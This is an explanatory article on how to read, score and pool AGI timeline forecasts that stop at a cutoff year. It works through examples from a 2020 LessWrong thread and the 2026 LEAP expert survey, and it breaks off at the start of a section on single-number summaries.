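# Probability forecasts that stop at a cutoff year, such as AGI timelines with no estimate afterwards

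## What it means for a forecast to stop at a cutoff year

Forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do almost any work a person can do, often give probabilities for a few years and then stop. Someone may estimate how likely AGI is by 2030, 2040 and 2050, but give no estimate for 2060 or 2100. The last year with a probability is the cutoff year. Such a forecast is a partial distribution, which covers when the event happens up to the cutoff year but assigns no probabilities to dates after it. AI forecasters have no settled name for the practice. Statisticians who study survival times and meteorologists who warn of floods also work with partial distributions, and they have developed most of the theory.

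For example, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a probability of about 60% in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that by the end of 2028 a frontier AI model will be able to train its own successor without human help. If pushed, he would give 30% for 2027. He gave no probability for 2029 or any later year, but he said that if it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the current technological paradigm has some fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent a way past it.

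An older forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), gives a probability only for AGI by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for a contest with a demanding definition of AGI, roughly AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They listed the software, hardware and political steps they thought necessary, estimated the chance of each succeeding by 2043 given success in the earlier ones, and multiplied these probabilities to get 0.4%. Every estimate is specific to 2043, so anyone who wanted a figure for 2053 would have to redo them.

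### Arrival dates, F(t) and two invented forecasters

T is the time at which AGI arrives. A distribution over arrival dates assigns a probability to every period in which AGI could arrive, and another to the possibility that it never does. The cumulative probability F(t) is the probability that AGI has arrived by time t. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) use F in the same way at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology for the hours until a river floods.

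F cannot fall as t grows, because an event that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2040. The probabilities of all possible outcomes, including that the event never happens, must add up to one.

Two invented forecasters serve as a running example. Forecaster A gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 30% by 2040 and 50% by 2050. Forecaster B gives 30%, 60% and 80% for the same years. "By 2030" means by the end of 2030, and neither forecaster gives a probability for later dates. Subtracting each cumulative figure from the next gives the probability that AGI arrives between those two dates. A therefore gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2030, 20% in 2031–2040 and 20% in 2041–2050, and B gives 30%, 30% and 20%.

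### Four readings of "no estimate after 2050"

The chance of AGI by 2040 that a reader attributes to A depends on how the reader interprets her silence about the years after 2050, even though she seems to have already given that chance.

One could read the missing estimate as a zero chance of AGI after 2050. A's probabilities then add up to 10 + 20 + 20 = 50%, but they need to total 100%, so on this reading she has no coherent chance of AGI by 2040 until somebody changes the figures. The usual change is renormalising, which means dividing each probability before the cutoff by their total. A's three periods become 20%, 40% and 40%, and her chance of AGI by 2040 doubles from 30% to 60%.

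The 60% is a valid conditional probability. It is A's chance of AGI by 2040 if AGI arrives by 2050, and multiplying it by her 50% chance of AGI by 2050 gives back the 30%. It becomes misleading when somebody drops the condition. Renormalised, B's figures become 37.5%, 75% and 100%. The two forecasters' figures for 2040 are now 15 points apart instead of 30, and their figures for 2050 are both 100%, although neither forecaster is certain of AGI by then.

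A much more sceptical forecaster who gave 1%, 3% and 5% would get the same 20%, 60% and 100% as A after the division. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (Holzmann and Klar, 2016) shows that, in general, two renormalised forecasts are identical if and only if the originals are proportional to each other over the region in question. Renormalising therefore keeps the relative odds of the dates but discards the total probability given to the period before the cutoff.

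The most literal reading takes A's figures as stated. She gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2040 and 50% by 2050, so the other 50% belongs to AGI after 2050 or never. This remainder, 1 minus F(cutoff), is the tail mass. B's tail mass is 20%. A never says how her tail mass divides between the years after 2050 and never.

A forecaster may also compare dates with one another without saying how likely any of them is. If A had published only a curve without a scale, a reader could tell that she considered the 2030s twice as likely as the years up to 2030, and the 2040s as likely as the 2030s. Medical statisticians have a formula for this situation. *Non-parametric cure rate estimation under insufficient follow-up using extremes* (2018) gives it as F(t) = p × F₀(t), where p is the share of patients who will ever have the event and F₀ describes the timing among those who do. A's curve would give F₀(2040)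 = 60%, but p, here her probability of AGI by 2050, could be anything. If p is 5%, her probability of AGI by 2040 is 3%, and if p is 90%, it is 54%. A reader could tell only that it lies somewhere from 0 to 60%. The same problem arises when a renormalised curve is published without its original total.

Finally, A may think no single number describes her belief and give a range, say 40% to 60% for AGI by 2050. A belief stated as a range or set of probabilities is called an imprecise probability. If she keeps the same relative odds among the earlier periods, her chance of AGI by 2040 runs from 24% to 36%. If she is vague only about what comes after 2050, that chance stays at 30%.

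| Reading of A's silence | AGI by 2040 | AGI after 2050 or never |
|---|---|---|
| Zero afterwards | no coherent answer; 60% after renormalising | 0% |
| Tail mass not divided among dates | 30% | 50% |
| Relative odds only, total withheld | 0% to 60% | 0% to 100% |
| Range of 40% to 60% by 2050, same relative odds | 24% to 36% | 40% to 60% |

The choice is easy for A and B as described, because stating F(2050) also fixes the probability of "after 2050 or never" at 1 − F(2050). The forecasts leave out only how that probability is divided among the later years and never. The same is true of the real forecasts above. Clark leaves about 40% for "after 2028 or never", and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leave 99.6% for "after 2043 or never". The relative-odds reading applies only if the forecaster withheld the total, and the zero reading applies only if the forecast reaches 100% at the cutoff.

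The stated figures also limit A's and B's possible estimates for later years. Because F cannot fall, A's chance of AGI by 2060 lies between 50% and 100%, and B's between 80% and 100%. B is more confident than A in every year they both mention, but may not be in later years. A might think AGI certain by 2060 while B puts his whole remaining 20% on "never", and both views would be consistent with their stated figures.

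### The later-or-never outcome

A partial distribution with a known tail mass becomes complete if we count everything after 2050, together with "never", as a single later-or-never outcome. A's forecast then covers four outcomes: AGI by 2030 (10%), in 2031–2040 (20%), in 2041–2050 (20%), and later or never (50%). B gives the same outcomes 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. Each set of probabilities adds up to 100%, so both forecasts are complete distributions on a coarser list of outcomes, just as "rain, snow or dry" is a complete list for someone who doesn't care how many millimetres fall.

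In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) use the same approach in a general form. They leave the forecast unchanged over the observable range and combine all the remaining probability into a single extra outcome, which they write as an asterisk.

The coarser list is enough to answer some questions but not others. A's median, the date by which she gives AGI an even chance of arriving, is the end of 2050, and B's is somewhere in the 2030s. But the list doesn't determine A's mean arrival date. If all her remaining probability were on 2051, moving it to 2500 would raise her mean by about 225 years without changing any figure she has stated. If she gives any probability to AGI never arriving, she has no finite mean.

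Several mathematical terms nearly describe such a forecast. One is a sub-probability measure, which is an assignment of probabilities that total at most one. A's probabilities for dates up to 2050 form such a measure, with a total of 50%, but the term does not indicate what the remaining 50% represents.

A defective (or improper) distribution is a narrower idea from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event. Its F levels off below one, and the gap is the probability that the event never happens. Suppose A gave AGI a 20% chance of never arriving. Her F would climb from 50% in 2050 towards 80% without ever reaching it. Vila, Nakano and Dorea (2026), in *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals*, point out that a defective distribution becomes an ordinary one if "never" is added to the possible outcomes as a point at infinity,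 and they call the distinction "merely terminological". A's forecast may not be defective in this sense. If she is privately sure that AGI will arrive by 2200, her full F reaches one, and only the part she published falls short.

The closest fit is a right-censored forecast. An observation is right-censored when we know only that an event had not happened by a certain time. For example, a doctor who loses touch with a patient after five years knows only that the patient lived at least that long. Taggart and colleagues extend the idea from observations to forecasts. Their river model runs 168 hours ahead, and when the simulated river stays below flood level throughout, they know only that the predicted flood time exceeds 168 hours. In their notation, the cumulative probability F keeps its values before the cutoff and jumps to one at the cutoff.

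On a graph, this puts A's entire tail mass in a spike at the end of 2050. As Jonkers and colleagues explain, the value at the cutoff stands for the whole region beyond it. The spike therefore does not mean that A expects AGI at the cutoff.

### Proper scoring rules, the log score and CRPS

Comparing A with B once the outcome is known requires a rule that turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) defines this property for a single yes-or-no event. A gives one such event, AGI by 2040, a probability of 30%. If the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, she expects a penalty of 0.61 when she reports 30%. Any other report gives her a higher expected penalty, such as 0.76 for 10% and 0.69 for 50%.

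Some plausible-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the reward were the probability that A gave to what happened. She would average 0.58 by reporting 30% and 0.70 by reporting zero, so she would score better by ruling out something she thinks quite possible. Taggart and colleagues use the linear score, the version of this rule for continuous dates, as their example of an improper rule. In their simulation, a forecaster who systematically predicted failures too early got the best linear score, ahead of one who used the same information correctly.

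The logarithmic penalty, or log score, is minus the logarithm of the probability, or density, that a forecast gave to what happened. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits it to Good in 1952. It applies directly to A's and B's probabilities for the four outcomes. If AGI arrives in 2035, A's penalty is 1.61 because she gave that decade 20%, and B's is 1.20 because he gave it 30%. If 2050 ends without AGI, A's penalty is 0.69 because she gave later-or-never 50%, and B's is 1.61 because he gave it 20%.

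CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score, compares whole curves. It is the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative curve and the outcome's step, added up over time. The step is zero before the event and one from then on, so for an event at time t

CRPS(F, t) = ∫ (1{s ≥ t} − F(s))² ds,

where 1{s ≥ t} is the step. Take someone who gives even odds to two dates, the end of 2030 and the end of 2040, and rules out all others. Their F is 0 until the end of 2030, one half for ten years, and 1 after that. If AGI arrives at the end of 2030, the gap is one half for ten years and the score is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, measured in years. If it arrives ten years after the later date, at the end of 2050, the score is 2.5 plus a further ten years of a full gap, or 12.5.

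CRPS and the log score can disagree sharply. If AGI had come at the end of 2035, which this forecaster ruled out, CRPS would still be 2.5, the same as for a date to which they had given half their probability, but the log score would be infinite. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) objects to CRPS because it can favour outcomes near the middle of a forecast no matter how little probability the forecaster put there, and recommends always including the log score in an evaluation.

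The full CRPS can't be computed for a forecast with a cutoff, because it sums over all time and A gave no F after 2050. Even if AGI arrived in 2035, the years after 2050 would still add an unknown amount to her penalty. If she gave "never" a 20% chance, each of those years would add at least 0.04, so the sum would be infinite. Flood forecasters deal with this by stopping the sum at the cutoff.

### Why forecasters stop early

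Some forecasters stop because they think they know too little about the far future to continue. Weather and river forecasters have a definite limit because their simulations end at a fixed hour, but AI forecasters have to judge where their knowledge runs out. Clark believes that automated AI research would take the world into a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". Anyone who agrees, and who expects such automation well before 2050, has a reason to distrust their own dates for anything later.

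Other forecasts concern an event that may never happen, which is common outside AI. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (2007) gives as examples stock prices that never reach $100 and marriages that never end in divorce. It explains that eventual failure is certain in a model that includes every cause of failure, but a model of only one cause must allow for cases in which that cause never occurs. AGI looks to me like the single-cause case, whether a forecaster is cautious or confident, since a lasting ban or a ruinous war could come first.

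"Never" also complicates surveys that ask for dates. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), Müller and Bostrom report an older survey that asked experts for the years by which they would see a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of high-level machine intelligence, rather than for the probability by a given year. Respondents could pick any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". For the 50% mark, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Müller and Bostrom attribute the difference to outliers, which can lie far in the future but not in the past. A "never" answer can't be included in a mean, although a median can count it as later than every date. Forecaster A could have answered 2030 for 10% and 2050 for 50%. If her whole tail mass belongs to "never", she would tick that box for 90%.

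Sometimes nobody needs the later dates. Taggart and colleagues mention warranties and insurance policies, which run for a fixed term. A manufacturer who guarantees a pump for two years wants to know how many pumps will fail in that time, but whether the rest last five years or fifty doesn't affect the cost of the guarantee. Similarly, a government drawing up a plan to 2050 could use an AGI forecast that stops at that year.

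The reason a forecast stops matters to anyone who wants to extend it. If A stopped at 2050 because her client's plan ends there, she may well have estimates for later years that she would give if asked, and a smooth curve extended past 2050 might come close to them. If she stopped because she had no idea about later years, the same curve attributes beliefs to her that she declined to state. Her three figures are the same in both cases, so the curve's fit to them cannot show why she stopped.

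## The 2020 LessWrong thread: averaging forecasts that end in 2100

Ngo, Kokotajlo and Pace, in *Forecasting Thread* (2020), asked users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, to post curves showing their probabilities for when human-level AGI would arrive, so that readers could compare them. Forecasters drew the curves in Elicit, a tool from the research organisation Ought. They chose the start and end of as many periods, or bins, as they liked and entered the probability that AGI would arrive within each. For example, a single bin could record a 50% chance that AGI would arrive before 2050. The curve ran from 1 January 2021 to 1 January 2100. A separate box beside the graph held the probability that AGI would arrive later or never.

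All the forecasts therefore had the same cutoff, and each included a later-or-never outcome. Some people still misstated the probability of that outcome. Pace's first curve put probability into 2080–2100 that he had meant for the box. Tim Dettmers, who worked on large language models, made a more serious mistake. He thought ordinary computers would never be powerful enough for AGI but quantum computers might be, around 2035 to 2037, so he drew a peak at those years and nothing afterwards. With the box left empty, his curve implied that AGI was certain by 2037, but he thought AGI would never come if quantum computing failed. Another forecaster, Ethan Perez, asked whether he had meant to use the box, and Dettmers updated his forecast.

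### How much probability went past 2100

*Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* (2020), Ngo's follow-up, counts 14 forecasters. Their probabilities that AGI would arrive after 2100 or never varied widely. Perez gave 15%, made up of 5% for not finding the right insights by 2100, 5% for having the insights but too little computing power, and 5% for planning errors and unknowns. Kokotajlo also gave 15%. Pace started at 30%, mostly because he hoped humanity would agree to hold off building AGI, and halved it after another user called that wildly optimistic. One forecaster with a median of 2079 gave 39% and later cut it to about 25%.

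The user Mati Roy put the probability of no AGI by 2100 at 78%, split into 26% for AGI after 2100 and 52% for never. Elicit had no place to record that split.

A user called datscilly relied mainly on a rule that gives even odds that AGI will take as long again as the field of AI has already existed. Counting from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, that was 64 years. Under this rule the chance of still having no AGI after t more years is 64/(64 + t), which comes to about 44% in 2100 and 11% after 500 years. The rule describes the whole future, so for datscilly the cutoff came from the tool and not from a lack of opinion about later dates. (The posted forecast also took account of the chance that existing methods would succeed sooner, so its tail need not have been 44%.)

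The organisers averaged the 14 forecasts, weighting each in proportion to the votes on its comment. The combined forecast had a median of 20 June 2047 and a most likely date of 2 November 2033. About a fifth of its probability was on AGI arriving after 2100 or never. The individual medians ranged from June 2030 to "after 2100".

These figures deserve some caution because readers may have voted for a comment because they liked its reasoning or its author, and neither guarantees accuracy. The forecasters also had different events in mind. Dettmers required a system that makes no silly mistakes, while Rohin Shah forecast "transformative" AI, meaning AI with a very large economic effect. Ngo shared the combined numbers "mostly for curiosity's sake".

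The fixed range made it easy to add other people's forecasts. Holden Karnofsky later wrote on his blog that transformative AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. These are cumulative probabilities, like those of forecasters A and B. A LessWrong user copied them into Elicit, put the remaining third in the box, and could then compare it with the thread's fifth.

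### Averaging probabilities

A weighted average of probabilities is a linear pool. If forecaster i has weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to one, the pooled chance of AGI by time t is

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t).

Forecast A gives probabilities of 10%, 30% and 50% by 2030, 2040 and 2050, and forecast B gives 30%, 60% and 80%. Their linear pool with equal weights is 20%, 45% and 65%. Its tail mass is 35%, the average of A's 50% and B's 20%.

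The pooled figure for a year uses only the forecasters' figures for that year. A bet proposed in the thread worked the same way. Kokotajlo gave AGI a 39% chance before 2030 and Sammy Martin gave it 5%, so another user suggested odds based on the average, 22%. Martin would pay Kokotajlo $78 if AGI came before 2030, and Kokotajlo would pay Martin $22 if it didn't. Each man would expect to gain $17 by his own probabilities. Their views about later years didn't affect the terms, although Kokotajlo objected that money would be of little use to him if he won.

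Problems begin when someone renormalises, because the result depends on whether they do it before or after averaging:

| Calculation for A and B | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average only | 20% | 45% | 65% |
| Renormalise each forecast, then average | 28.75% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Average, then renormalise | 30.8% | 69.2% | 100% |

The second and third rows both describe when AGI arrives if it arrives by 2050, but they weight the forecasters differently. If we renormalise first, A's and B's conditional forecasts count equally. If we average first, each conditional forecast counts in proportion to the probability that forecaster gave to AGI by 2050. A gave 50% and B gave 80%, so A's weight is 50/130, or about 38%, and B's is 80/130, or about 62%. The third row is earlier than the second because it gives more weight to B, who expects AGI sooner.

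The two-point difference grows when the forecasters' totals are further apart. If the sceptic who gave 1%, 3% and 5% replaces A, the second row doesn't change, because the sceptic's renormalised figures are the same as A's. But averaging the sceptic with B first and then renormalising gives 36.5% by 2030 and 74.1% by 2040. The sceptic then has only about 6% of the weight, because someone who thinks AGI by 2050 is very unlikely contributes little probability to any earlier date.

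We have a good reason to average the forecasts before renormalising them. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, point out that a linear pool has the same form as an average over models, in which each weight is the probability that a model is correct. Suppose we give A and B even odds of having the right model and then learn that AGI arrives by 2050. B thought this more likely than A did, so by Bayes' rule we should now favour B by 80 to 50. Averaging first produces these weights, whereas renormalising first keeps them equal, as if we had learned nothing about which forecaster to trust.

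Renormalising one forecast before averaging can still make sense if somebody supplies the missing probability of AGI before the cutoff. Perez wanted to combine his own forecast with datscilly's, and a member of the Elicit team did it for him. The combination gave 25% to Perez's scenario of AGI from existing methods, 60% to datscilly's forecast renormalised to dates before 2100, and 15% to later or never. It keeps datscilly's relative odds among the years before 2100 but takes the chance of AGI by 2100 from Perez, so datscilly's opinion about the tail has no influence. The result is a proper distribution with a median of 2040, compared with 2046 in Perez's original forecast. Perez thought the new forecast represented his beliefs better, but he suspected some double counting, because datscilly's curve arguably already included the possibility of AGI from existing methods.

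### Multiplying probabilities

A logarithmic pool uses multiplication instead of addition. For each outcome x, we raise each forecaster's probability to the power of their weight and multiply the results:

p(x) ∝ p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂ × … × pₙ(x)^wₙ.

The sign ∝ means that we then divide by the total over all outcomes so that the probabilities add up to one. For two forecasters with equal weights, this amounts to taking the square root of the product of their probabilities. With a single later-or-never outcome, the calculation for A and B is:

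| | By 2030 | 2031–2040 | 2041–2050 | Later or never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Square root of product | 17.3% | 24.5% | 20.0% | 31.6% | 93.4% |
| Logarithmic pool | 18.5% | 26.2% | 21.4% | 33.8% | 100% |

The pooled chance of AGI by 2050 is about 66%, close to the linear pool's 65%.

Now suppose A splits her 50% for after 2050 into 40% for 2051–2100 and 10% for later than 2100 or never, and B splits his 20% into 5% and 15%. Their figures for the years up to 2050 stay the same. But the square roots for the two new outcomes are 14.1% and 12.2%, which add up to 26.4% before rounding, compared with 31.6% for the undivided tail. After rescaling, the chance of AGI by 2050 rises to about 70%.

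This happens because a logarithmic pool gives an outcome much probability only if both forecasters do. A and B both give the tail some probability but disagree about how to divide it, and each disagreement shrinks the product. The result would have stayed at 66% if B had divided his tail in the same proportions as A, 80% to 20%, but any other division raises it.

In the extreme case, A might be certain that AGI will come by 2100 if it hasn't by 2050, while B puts his whole remaining 20% on never. One of them then assigns zero probability to each outcome in the tail, so the logarithmic pool makes AGI by 2050 certain, even though neither forecaster gave it more than 80%. From their published figures alone, we can conclude only that the logarithmic pool's probability of AGI by 2050 is between 66% and 100%, whereas the linear pool's is 65% however they divide their tails.

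Zeros before the cutoff can also cause problems. Dettmers described AGI as impossible between 2037 and 2100. If the organisers had used a logarithmic pool and entered his view as zeros, the combined forecast would have given those years no probability, whatever the other 13 people thought. For this reason, Koliander and colleagues study the logarithmic pool only for forecasts that give every possible value some probability. In a linear pool, Dettmers's zeros only lower the average.

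Elicit collected a full curve up to 2100, so the organisers could have multiplied the 14 forecasts together at each date in that range. But they would have had to treat everything in the box as a single outcome, even though Roy, unlike others, had divided his. The combined chance of AGI by 2100 would have depended on a choice in the tool's design.

### Why neither method does everything

Dietrich and List (2014) explain in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that a linear pool's probability for an event depends only on the individuals' probabilities for that event. Leaving the tail undivided therefore doesn't change the pooled probabilities of earlier outcomes. Dietrich and List credit Kevin McConway with proving in 1981 that this property is equivalent to marginalisation, which means that merging outcomes before pooling gives the same answer as merging them afterwards. A's and B's later-or-never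 outcome is one such merger. If there are at least three possible outcomes, linear pools are the only ones with this property that keep a unanimous opinion unchanged.

Dietrich and List give a practical argument for the property. If pooled probabilities depended on the list of outcomes, an organiser could alter them by adding a question. In the example above, an organiser who wanted a higher figure for AGI by 2050 could get one from the logarithmic pool, but not from the linear pool, by asking A and B about 2100 without changing either forecaster's mind.

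*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) objects that marginalisation discards useful information. In its example, somebody who wants professors' opinions also asks for the probability that Nixon was an extraterrestrial, and intends to ignore any professor who gives a positive answer. A method that pools each event separately, with fixed weights, cannot use that answer to discount the professor's other opinions. The same could happen with a tail. If B's 20% were all on the year 2075, and he couldn't explain why, we might reasonably trust his figure for 2040 less. That seems a reason to choose the weights after looking at the complete forecasts. The logarithmic pool would also respond to B's odd tail, but by changing the totals rather than by trusting him less, so this isn't a reason to use it.

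The logarithmic pool has a different advantage, called external Bayesianity. If all the forecasters receive the same new evidence and agree on how likely that evidence was under each outcome, updating each forecast and then pooling gives the same result as pooling and then updating. Renormalising is one such update, because it conditions on AGI arriving by the cutoff. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) describes this special case. For A and B, renormalising before or after pooling gives 28.0% by 2030, 67.6% by 2040 and 100% by 2050. These conditional figures don't depend on how A and B divide their tails.

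The passing of time is another such update. If 2030 ends without AGI, A's chance of AGI by 2050 becomes 40/90, or 44.4%, and B's becomes 50/70, or 71.4%. Averaging these updated forecasts gives 57.9%, while averaging first and then updating gives 45/80, or 56.25%. With the logarithmic pool and a single later-or-never outcome, both methods give 58.5%. Anyone maintaining a linear pool on a website would therefore have to choose between pooling the forecasters' latest figures and updating the old average.

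No formula can have both properties unless it copies one forecaster and ignores the rest, according to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), which cites work by O'Hagan and colleagues. It also reports a reply from Dennis Lindley and from Genest and Zidek (1986), whose *Combining Probability Distributions* is the classic review of the subject. They argued that a pooled distribution isn't any one person's belief, so it need not behave like one. That makes the conflict less worrying, but anyone who publishes a pooled forecast still has to choose a method.

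Dietrich and List think linear pooling can be justified as a fair representation of people's opinions but not as the best use of their evidence. They favour geometric averaging, also called logarithmic pooling, when the opinions rest on shared information. The LessWrong forecasters had much the same public evidence, including the recent results from OpenAI's language model GPT-3, so on this argument the organisers should perhaps have averaged the forecasts geometrically.

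The cutoff, however, makes a linear pool the better choice on balance, because it requires only the figures that forecasters gave. A logarithmic pool also requires each forecaster's division of the tail, which a partial distribution doesn't include. Linear pooling is also the usual way to combine predictive distributions, according to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011). For forecasts that share a cutoff, it is safer to average the original probabilities, keep the averaged tail mass, and renormalise afterwards if a conditional forecast is needed. A logarithmic pool is still attractive when the only question is when AGI will arrive if it arrives before the cutoff.

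### Averaging dates

We can average dates instead of probabilities. A quantile is the date by which a forecaster's cumulative probability reaches a given level, such as 50% for the median. Forecaster A reaches 30% at the end of 2040 and forecaster B at the end of 2030, so their average date for 30% is the end of 2035.

This works only for levels that every forecaster reaches before the cutoff. B reaches 60% at the end of 2040, but A has reached only 50% by the end of 2050. Her date for 60% is after 2050, so the average is later than 2045, with no upper limit. If she puts more than 40% on the event never happening, she has no date for 60%, so there is no average. Entering 2050 in place of her missing date would give 2045, which is earlier than any possible answer. In the thread, Roy's forecast reached only about 21% by 2100, so the organisers could not have averaged all 14 dates for any higher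 level, including the median, which is the date most readers want.

Taking the median date instead of the average avoids much of this problem, because a date past the cutoff only has to be ranked after the earlier ones. If the sceptic joins A and B, B reaches 50% in the 2030s, A at the end of 2050, and the sceptic later or never. The median is the end of 2050 whether the sceptic would have said 2060 or never. With an odd number of forecasters, this method works as long as more than half of them reach the level before the cutoff. With 14, the median falls between the seventh and eighth dates, so at least eight forecasters must reach the level. If fewer do, it may only be possible to say "after 2100".

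The middle date leaves out much of what the outlying forecasters believe. If the sceptic raised his chance of AGI by 2050 from 5% to 45%, the middle date for 50% would still be the end of 2050, but the three forecasters' linear pool for 2050 would rise from 45% to about 58%.

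## The 2026 LEAP survey: a probability before 2100, then a conditional year

Even someone who thinks AGI is unlikely this century can give a median date if the question tells them to assume that AGI arrives before the cutoff. A separate question must then ask how likely they think that assumption is. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey that asked both questions.

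The survey was the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make monthly forecasts about AI. Members of the public also answer, as do superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records from earlier forecasting tournaments. At least 264 experts and superforecasters took part in wave 8, since that many completed both it and the first wave.

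### The question and the answers

The Institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, and running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This definition is demanding because falling short in a single office job would rule a system out.

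Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expect this to happen, if it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. If it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

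Strictly speaking, these are forecasts of what the panel will say. titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, showed how much that can matter in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, a criticism of an earlier LEAP question about "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel would report it 90% of the time if it happened and 20% of the time if progress had been slow. Their probability that the panel reports rapid progress is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

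If the panel were that unreliable, an 80% chance of AGI would become a 76% chance of majority agreement, but a 20% chance would become 34%. This problem would therefore affect the experts' early dates more than their total probability for the century.

Another flaw in the earlier question was that it asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description of progress, which is not a probability. The AGI question avoids this by asking for the probability of a majority. The LEAP team told titotal that they ask about the panel because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, so nobody could score a forecast of progress itself. This reason seems stronger for AGI, whose definition people dispute even more. Below, "AGI before 2100" is short for a panel majority agreeing that AGI exists.

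The answers are also a few months old, and forecasts in this field have been changing. Experts in the same survey predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the research organisation METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Later in the year, many people reconsidered their timelines in response to a METR report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

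### From conditional to unconditional dates

Let p be the probability of AGI before 2100, and let G(t) be the probability that AGI arrives by the end of year t if it arrives before 2100. The unconditional probability is

F(t) = p × G(t).

G is what renormalising would produce from F, so multiplying by p undoes the renormalisation. The panelists named years, but we can turn those years into values of G. If half the experts give 2050 or earlier as their even-odds year, then half of them think AGI at least 50% likely by 2050, which makes the median G(2050) 50%. With p at 80%, the experts' figures become:

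| By the end of | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Calculation | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 0.25 | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 0.50 | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 0.75 | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 0.8 × 1 | 80% |

The tail mass is 20%, for AGI in 2100 or later or never.

On these figures, the unconditional probability of AGI is 40% by the end of 2050 and 60% by the end of 2065. If it rises in a straight line between those dates, it reaches 50% in mid-2058. If instead the hazard is constant, meaning that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year provided it hasn't arrived already, it reaches 50% in 2057. The experts' unconditional median is therefore about 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years later than the published 2050.

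The unconditional date for any other level is the date when the conditional curve reaches that level divided by p. Superforecasters give AGI an 80% chance before 2100, so their unconditional median is the date when their conditional curve reaches 50/80, or 62.5%. That is also later than their published median of 2047, by which they give AGI a 40% chance. With only one conditional year, we can't say how much later.

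The conversion matters when someone compares the panel with a forecaster who gives unconditional dates. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* (2026), gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median is about 24 years earlier than the LEAP experts' unconditional median, but a reader who used their conditional one would think the gap was 16. (Part of the gap may come from definitions, since Alexander requires only that AI be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.)

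None of this is possible when a forecaster gives a conditional year but no probability for the condition. Sentinel, a forecasting team, asked its members when AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task would arrive, on the condition that there is no catastrophe and that neither governments nor the developers slow things down. The individual medians were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. If the forecaster who answered 2031 thinks the condition 90% likely, their unconditional chance by that year is at least 45%. If they think it 40% likely, we know only that the chance is at least 20%. (It could be higher in both cases, because such an AI might arrive despite a slowdown.)

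### Multiplying medians is only approximate

The table above multiplies one group median by another. Ideally, we would multiply each expert's two answers and take the median of the products, which may be different.

Suppose the panel had two members, C and D. C gives AGI before 2100 a 95% chance and, if it comes by then, a 20% chance of coming by 2050. D gives 65% and 80%. The median of two numbers is their midpoint, so the group medians are 80% and 50%, as in LEAP, and their product is 40%. But C's probability of AGI by 2050 is 19% and D's is 52%, so the median is 35.5%.

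If C and D swapped their answers to the second question, the group medians would stay the same. Their own probabilities would become 76% and 13%, with a median of 44.5%. Someone who had only the group medians could not tell which panel produced them.

The problem may be smaller in a large group than in the two-person example, because the experts most confident of AGI before 2100 may also expect it soonest. If the two rankings matched exactly, the same expert would be in the middle of both and would also have the median product, so multiplying the medians would give the right answer. Real rankings are unlikely to match that well, so the 40% for 2050 is best treated as an estimate. The Institute could replace it with an exact figure, because it has each expert's answers. Experts who give AGI before 2100 less than a 50% chance would have no median year before the cutoff, but the Institute could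 still rank them after everyone who has one.

### Which summaries survive a cutoff

People often give a single number for their AGI timeline without saying what it summarises. In *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (2026), Koby Lewis recalls initially assuming that "two years" meant the mean of the speaker's distribution. But the mean can't be used if the speaker gives any probability to AGI never arriving.

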